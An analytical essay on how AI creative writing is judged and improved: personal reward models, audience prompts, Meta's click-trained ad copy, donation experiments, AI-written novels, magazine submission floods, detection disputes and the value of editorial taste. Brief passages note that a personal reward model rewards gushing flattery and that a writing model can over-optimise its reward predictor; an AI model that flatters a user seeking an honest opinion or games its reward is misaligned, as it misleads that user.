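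Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence for separate models. A reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness identified the more helpful answer 72.6% of the time, against 68.2% for an ordinary model trained on comparisons of both helpfulness and harm. A model trained only on comparisons of harm scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, against 25.1% for the ordinary model. However, the two sets of comparisons were made under different instructions, and differences in literary taste may be harder to learn.

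Providing the labels is a burden for individual readers. Cao and colleagues got most of the benefit of adapting AI judges to a dataset from its first 128 to 256 comparisons. At 250 words a minute, one reader would need more than nine hours to read 128 pairs of 550-word stories. A group can share that work, but its members may have different tastes, and Jiang and colleagues warn that predefined categories such as demographics or personality can lead to stereotypes.

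Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to have a language model describe a rater's habits in words. This can fail when the description isn't specific to the rater. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes an example from a task where raters judged whether two questions mean the same thing. The model wrote that the rater gives high scores to questions that paraphrase each other, which would be true of almost anyone who did the task properly.

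A personal judge also rewards flattery more. If most raters dislike gushing praise, their ratings lower its score in a shared reward model, but they don't affect the personal model of a user who enjoys it. This matters most when she wants an honest opinion, for example on her own manuscript.

### Naming the audience

A user can also say who the text is for. The developer would include this in the prompt for both the writer and the judge, so the audience would no longer be hidden context. The user doesn't have to label anything, and one model can serve many audiences.

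The evidence that this works is indirect. The poet experiment shows that prompts change what models write, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. Examples may be more useful than descriptions, since the rankings of literature reviews by Zhao and colleagues' judge came much closer to experts' rankings when it was given some of the experts' past decisions.

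Naming an audience in the prompt, such as "retired teachers", may only lead the model to write for a stereotype of that group. Many users can't describe their own taste, and those who describe it well give the model information it can use to flatter them. If the reward model wasn't given the audience during training, the writing model may have learned to please the average rater whatever the prompt says.

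Chakrabarty and colleagues' passages would make a good test of whether a judge uses information about the audience, because trained and general readers preferred different texts. Researchers could show a judge each pair twice, naming a different group as the audience each time, and count how often its verdict changes to match that group's preference.

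## What does this mean for automating creative work?

If the difficulty of judging quality holds back AI writing, automation should come first where an audience's response is quick, clear and easy to collect. The table compares four kinds of work on these criteria. The times are rough estimates that assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Kind of work | When the audience responds | Time for one reader to compare two versions | How clear the response is |
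|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising headline | Within hours | 5 seconds | Clicks are easy to count, though the advertiser may care more about sales |
| Fundraising message | Within days | 2 minutes | Donations are easy to count but rare |
| Chapter of a serial | Within days or weeks | 20 minutes | Readers who continue may be responding to earlier chapters |
| Literary novel | After months or decades | 12 hours | Sales, reviews and prizes can conflict |

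By this reasoning, headlines should be automated first and literary novels last. This has only partly happened. Advertising companies started training models on audience feedback early, but people also began publishing AI-written novels long before anyone had a reliable way to judge them.

### Advertising copy

In November 2023, Meta released a tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The first model behind it only imitated examples of rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta then trained a model on clicks. Advertisers had often tried several texts with the same picture and target audience, and thousands of Facebook users had in effect judged each text by clicking on it or ignoring it. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of these texts, based on which had drawn more clicks,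 and used it to train the model that writes the variations.

In a ten-week trial in early 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either the click-trained model or an improved imitation model. The click-trained model raised click-through rates by 6.7% (p = 0.03), which would take a rate of 2% to about 2.13%. Both groups had an AI tool and could still use their own words, so the trial measures the added effect of training on clicks, not whether AI copy outperforms human copy.

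In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) compared human-written and AI-written messages at Meta. In their largest test, 5.1 million people received a promotional email in one of 50 versions. People wrote ten of these, and a language model developed the other 40 from human drafts. Recipients opened the best AI version 45.1% more often than the best human one. The AI's lead was 46.7% in a test of push notifications and 36.2% in a second email test.

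In the largest test, the AI wrote 40 of the 50 versions and humans wrote 10, so the AI had four times as many chances to win. The AI wrote all of the top six, but this would happen about 24% of the time if AI and human versions came from the same range of quality. It wrote eight of the top ten, which matches its share of the 50. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the average human one. So a typical AI version was probably no better than a typical human one, and the AI's advantage came from having many versions and testing them to find the best. That advantage still matters to a company that can get drafts for almost nothing.

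A reward model trained on the advertiser's past tests had guided the AI's revisions and ranked the results. The version it ranked first finished 43rd of 50. Lee and colleagues argue that such a model doesn't have to pick the winner if it can help assemble a set that contains winners, and they note that its top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human one. But 30 versions drawn at random would include at least five of those six about 22% of the time. The test may understate how well the model ranks versions, because the model had already scored the AI versions in it highly. The test included no AI versions written without the model's guidance, so we can't tell how much that guidance contributed.

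The predictor was also easy to over-optimise. Lee and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on different experiments, to score texts after each round of revision. By its scores, a text revised once would beat the AI's first attempts about 59% of the time, but one revised three times would win only 54% of the time.

Other field tests found smaller differences or none. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Columbia and Harvard studied display ads on the platform Taboola, where much of the difference between ads lies in the pictures. According to MediaPost, 0.76% of views of the AI ads led to clicks, against 0.65% for human ones, but the two performed about equally once the researchers applied very tight statistical controls. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), ads by pairs of people and by people working with an AI did about equally well over 4.9 million views on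 the social network X, although an AI judge had rated the human-AI teams' text higher.

### Fundraising messages

A charity can count donations as easily as an advertiser counts clicks, but it gets far fewer donations than the advertiser gets clicks. Suppose 1% of people who receive a letter give money, and a better letter would raise this to 1.1%. Detecting the improvement reliably (80% power at the 5% level) would take about 163,000 recipients per letter. A charity with 5,000 supporters could reliably detect only a much larger improvement, roughly a doubling from 1% to 2%.

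Researchers get around this by giving participants money to donate. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants read six short social media posts for charities and could share a $0.10 bonus among the charities. Posts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than posts by humans in both experiments, which had 658 and 642 participants. The human writers were students with training in behavioural science in the first experiment and ordinary Americans competing for a reward in the second, not professional fundraisers. However, the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment outperformed professional canvassers in text chats.

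Figures from real campaigns mostly come from companies with a product to sell. Cogar (2025), in *How AI helped local newsrooms save time and drive results*, reports that 15 local news publishers used AI-assisted fundraising emails at the end of 2024, and that these converted 62.5% better than generic templates had a year earlier. The comparison was not randomized, and the two periods differed in other ways, including the presidential election in November 2024. The new emails were also tailored to each publication, so a person writing tailored emails might have achieved the same improvement.

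### Serials and novels

A platform that publishes a serial could show two versions of a chapter to random halves of its readers and count how many go on to the next one. To tell a 62% continuation rate from a 60% one, it would need about 9,300 readers per version, which a popular serial could supply. But readers who disliked the story have already left by chapter 30, so a high continuation rate there is weak evidence of how a new reader would respond. Choosing chapters this way would also favour cliffhangers over scenes that matter only months later. Nobody seems to have published a test of AI-written chapters on a serial's real readers.

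A comparable test of two versions of a novel is impractical. Detecting a 55:45 preference requires 784 readers, who would spend over 9,400 hours reading at 12 hours each. Waiting for sales takes even longer, and the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues suggests that sales would partly reflect chance and what other people bought.

This hasn't stopped people from publishing AI-written novels. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), from a company that sells AI writing software, reports that the novelist Coral Hart told the *Guardian* she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, by her own count, under 21 pen names. This could be profitable even if most of the novels fail. Suppose each novel costs $100 to produce and one in 50 earns $10,000. Publishing 50 costs $5,000 and brings in $10,000. The author doesn't need to know which one will sell, because she leaves readers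 to spend their time judging them.

Fiction generated for one person needs even less judging. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) cites a user who is "extremely addicted to ai story generators". Such a reader can ask for another story if she dislikes the first.

So the difficulty of judging helps predict where developers can improve a model with audience feedback, but it predicts less well where people will use one.

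### How good are the models now?

Ordinary readers already liked short stories by an AI model that is now old. In a 2026 study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories on similar themes, three from established literary journals and three by ChatGPT 4.0, according to the Greek magazine LiFO. The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine* reports that readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing. Readers also saw a label, sometimes false, identifying the author as human or AI, and they gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human, regardless of who had written them.

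With so many readers, chance differences between them can't explain the AI's lead. But there were only three stories on each side, so the lead may reflect an unlucky choice of human stories. Literary journals also don't select stories to please a random sample of adults.

Trained readers are harder to satisfy. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, they preferred AI passages only when the models had learned from a particular author's books. Those models were from 2024, and I expect newer ones to do better with the same readers. *Fabula* also says models' creative writing seems to be improving, but lists writers' complaints about clichés, missing subtext and predictable, moralising endings.

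There is much less evidence about long works. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) paid readers for about four hours' work on each book, and they still preferred human translations. But translators don't have to invent a plot, which may be where models differ most from people. *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI stories can be recognised by their narrative choices even without the surface style. A recognisable plot isn't necessarily bad, but readers may tire of it, and a 450-word passage wouldn't reveal this.

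Leaderboards such as *WritingBench* add little to this, because another model judges the writing. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared an automatic judge with human readers on 15 long stories. The judge's overall scores correlated with the readers' at 0.55, but its scores for style and creativity correlated with theirs at only 0.38. The readers also disagreed with each other about style, by an average of 9 points out of 100.

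### Has writing improved more slowly than mathematics and code?

Wei's verifier's law predicts that AI will improve more slowly at creative writing than at tasks whose results are easy to check. Early in 2025, Liu contrasted new reasoning models' impressive results in mathematics and competition programming with the argument over whether OpenAI's experimental fiction was any good. Around the same time, Drago found that GPT-4.5 wrote better than o1 pro, a model trained to reason. Both observations fit the law, but they are two people's impressions of models that are no longer current.

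Progress in mathematics and in story writing is difficult to compare because the two fields have no common scale. In mathematics, researchers can measure the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves. For stories, they mostly have one-off comparisons with different human writers and different readers. If ChatGPT 4.0 already outscored published stories with general readers, a later model could improve a lot without those readers' ratings changing much. I think progress in story writing has probably been slower by trained readers' standards, but nobody has measured it well enough to be sure.

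One could test this by having the same trained readers compare stories from successive models, without telling them which model wrote each one. Large, steady gains from models trained only on mathematics and code would count against the law, but gains from a better reward model for fiction would not, because that reward model would have made fiction easier to verify.

Advertising copy is another test of the law, because clicks make its success verifiable. The law suggests that training on clicks should produce large gains, but Meta's gain was only 6.7%. The same general approach made DeepSeek's model five times as accurate on a mathematics competition. These gains are in different units, and Meta used a small model. Whether someone clicks also depends on the product and the picture, and measuring clicks doesn't help a writer much if the copy has little influence on them.

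### When drafts cost almost nothing

*StoryScope* generated and analysed 51,336 stories for $4,400, or about 9 cents each. Paying an editor to spend even five minutes on each story would cost far more.

Magazines encountered this problem early. Neil Clarke, editor of the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, explained in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023) that the magazine stopped taking submissions in February 2023 because it was receiving more AI stories than it could handle. Willison (2023) quotes figures showing that Clarke had banned the senders of 38% of that month's submissions. Magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions suffered most, because websites about making money from writing sent people to them.

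Clarkesworld later reopened. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counts 14,805 submissions in 2025, about 130 a month more than in 2024. The total excludes AI stories that led to bans but includes stories he only suspects are AI-written, which also rose by about 130 a month. Generating a month's 130 extra stories would cost around $11, and reading them at five minutes each would take about 11 hours.

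Clarke rejects stories he is unsure about instead of spending time on them. That is sensible for a busy editor, but it means he will also reject stories by honest writers whose prose happens to resemble a model's.

A large number of weak stories also makes an editor's choices less reliable. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submitted stories are good, and on first reading an editor keeps 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. She keeps about 28, of which 18 are good. If 5,000 bad AI stories arrive as well, she keeps about 78, and still only 18 are good. The share of good stories among those she keeps falls from 65% to 23%, even though she judges each story as accurately as before.

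Software can do some of the sorting. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-generated texts in a collection of 24 benchmark datasets. This helps a magazine that wants only human work, but not anyone looking for the good stories among those that remain. Text from a model tuned on one author's books may also escape detection, as nearly all of it did in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study.

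Some editors have turned to writers they already know. Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026) describes other magazines closing submissions after Clarkesworld did, followed by a shift towards trusted sources of manuscripts. The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* reports a fear that book publishers will also rely more on connections. Much of the harm from easily produced drafts would then fall on new authors without connections.

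### Disputed books and prizes

Publishers can also let readers do the first round of selection by buying self-published books that have already found an audience. Agents and editors say AI use is especially common among such books, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos*.

*Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, was one of them. Futurism's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI* recounts that it became a minor hit with readers on TikTok and that Hachette published it in Britain, where it sold 1,800 print copies. Then readers began to suspect that a model had written much of it, and the detection company Pangram estimated that 78% of the text was AI-generated. In March 2026 Hachette withdrew the book and cancelled the American edition. Ballard denies using AI herself and blames someone who edited the book for her.

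The publisher Simon & Schuster took the opposite course with *Daggermouth*, a bestselling romance that also drew accusations of AI use. It said that detection tools produce false positives and that it stood by the author, who denies using AI. Even a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag ten of every 1,000 human-written manuscripts.

Prizes have the same difficulty. Readers online flagged three of the five winning entries for the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize as AI-generated, and a detection tool's results supported their suspicion. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive.

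The judges and early readers may still have been right about the quality of the writing. But if quality is how readers respond, it can change when they learn who wrote a book, as the false labels in the Villanova study suggest. A blind test measures only how people respond to the words, while a publisher has to predict how they will respond to the words and the author's name on the cover.

### Writers' and editors' jobs

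Field tests of AI copy don't measure what happens to the people who used to write it, but the newsroom campaigns give a little information about tasks. Each AI-assisted campaign took three hours of work, including human editing, compared with a typical 13 hours for a custom campaign. The newsrooms had previously used generic templates, though. Where a newsroom would have reused its template, the AI didn't save a writer ten hours and may have created three hours of work for an editor.

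*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) interviewed 21 writers who had compared human and AI prose in blind tests, and they saw the models as a threat to their livelihoods. They had just learned that they preferred a machine's prose, which probably made their fears stronger. Interviews like these don't measure the effect on jobs. To do that, economists would have to follow writers' earnings and commissions before and after clients adopted AI, and compare them with those of similar workers whose clients hadn't.

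### Is taste the scarce skill?

A good judge becomes more valuable when drafts are easy to produce in large numbers. By the best-of-n formula, raising the judge's correlation with quality from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.31 standard deviations of quality with ten drafts and 0.65 with 1,000. If models supply the drafts, spending should go to whoever can choose between them.

Drago expects people to keep an advantage in taste for some time. By taste he means "an opinionated vision for what something should be", and the judgement and conviction to pursue it before there is evidence that it will work. Training a model to have taste is hard because that evidence comes late. To reward a model for choosing good ideas for companies, for example, someone might have to let it found the companies and wait to see which succeeded.

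Some evidence suggests that human involvement helps in practice. *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising* (2026) reports that a system combining a tailored model with human involvement produced better search advertisements than people or standard models did, though possibly at a higher cost per click. The improvement may have come as much from tailoring the model as from human taste. Trained readers' judgments of fiction are better evidence, since the readers agreed with one another far more than chance would predict, while many AI judges barely did better than chance.

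The opposing view is that companies can learn taste from audience data or do without it. Meta's model learned it from clicks. Its 50-version email test didn't require taste, because nobody had to know in advance which version would win. *LOLA* (2024) combined a model's predictions with live testing of headlines from the website Upworthy, and in simulations on past data this beat either method alone. Human experts set a low standard for such systems, since political professionals could barely predict which messages would persuade.

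I think this second view is mostly right for headlines. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a history of randomised tests and quick feedback, which small advertisers may lack. They also measured opens, not purchases, and someone still had to decide that opens were worth having.

For novels, testing comes too late and there is little data, so an editor with even a little foresight is worth paying, though her foresight may be hard to prove. Many of the writers interviewed for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own criteria for good prose. They seem too hard on themselves, because they had chosen the passage they thought better, and learning that a machine wrote it doesn't make that choice a mistake.

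Even if taste becomes scarce, it may not support many careers. One editor can choose among drafts that would once have taken dozens of writers to produce. Drago himself worries about this, observing that there are "far fewer Shakespeares than email writers".
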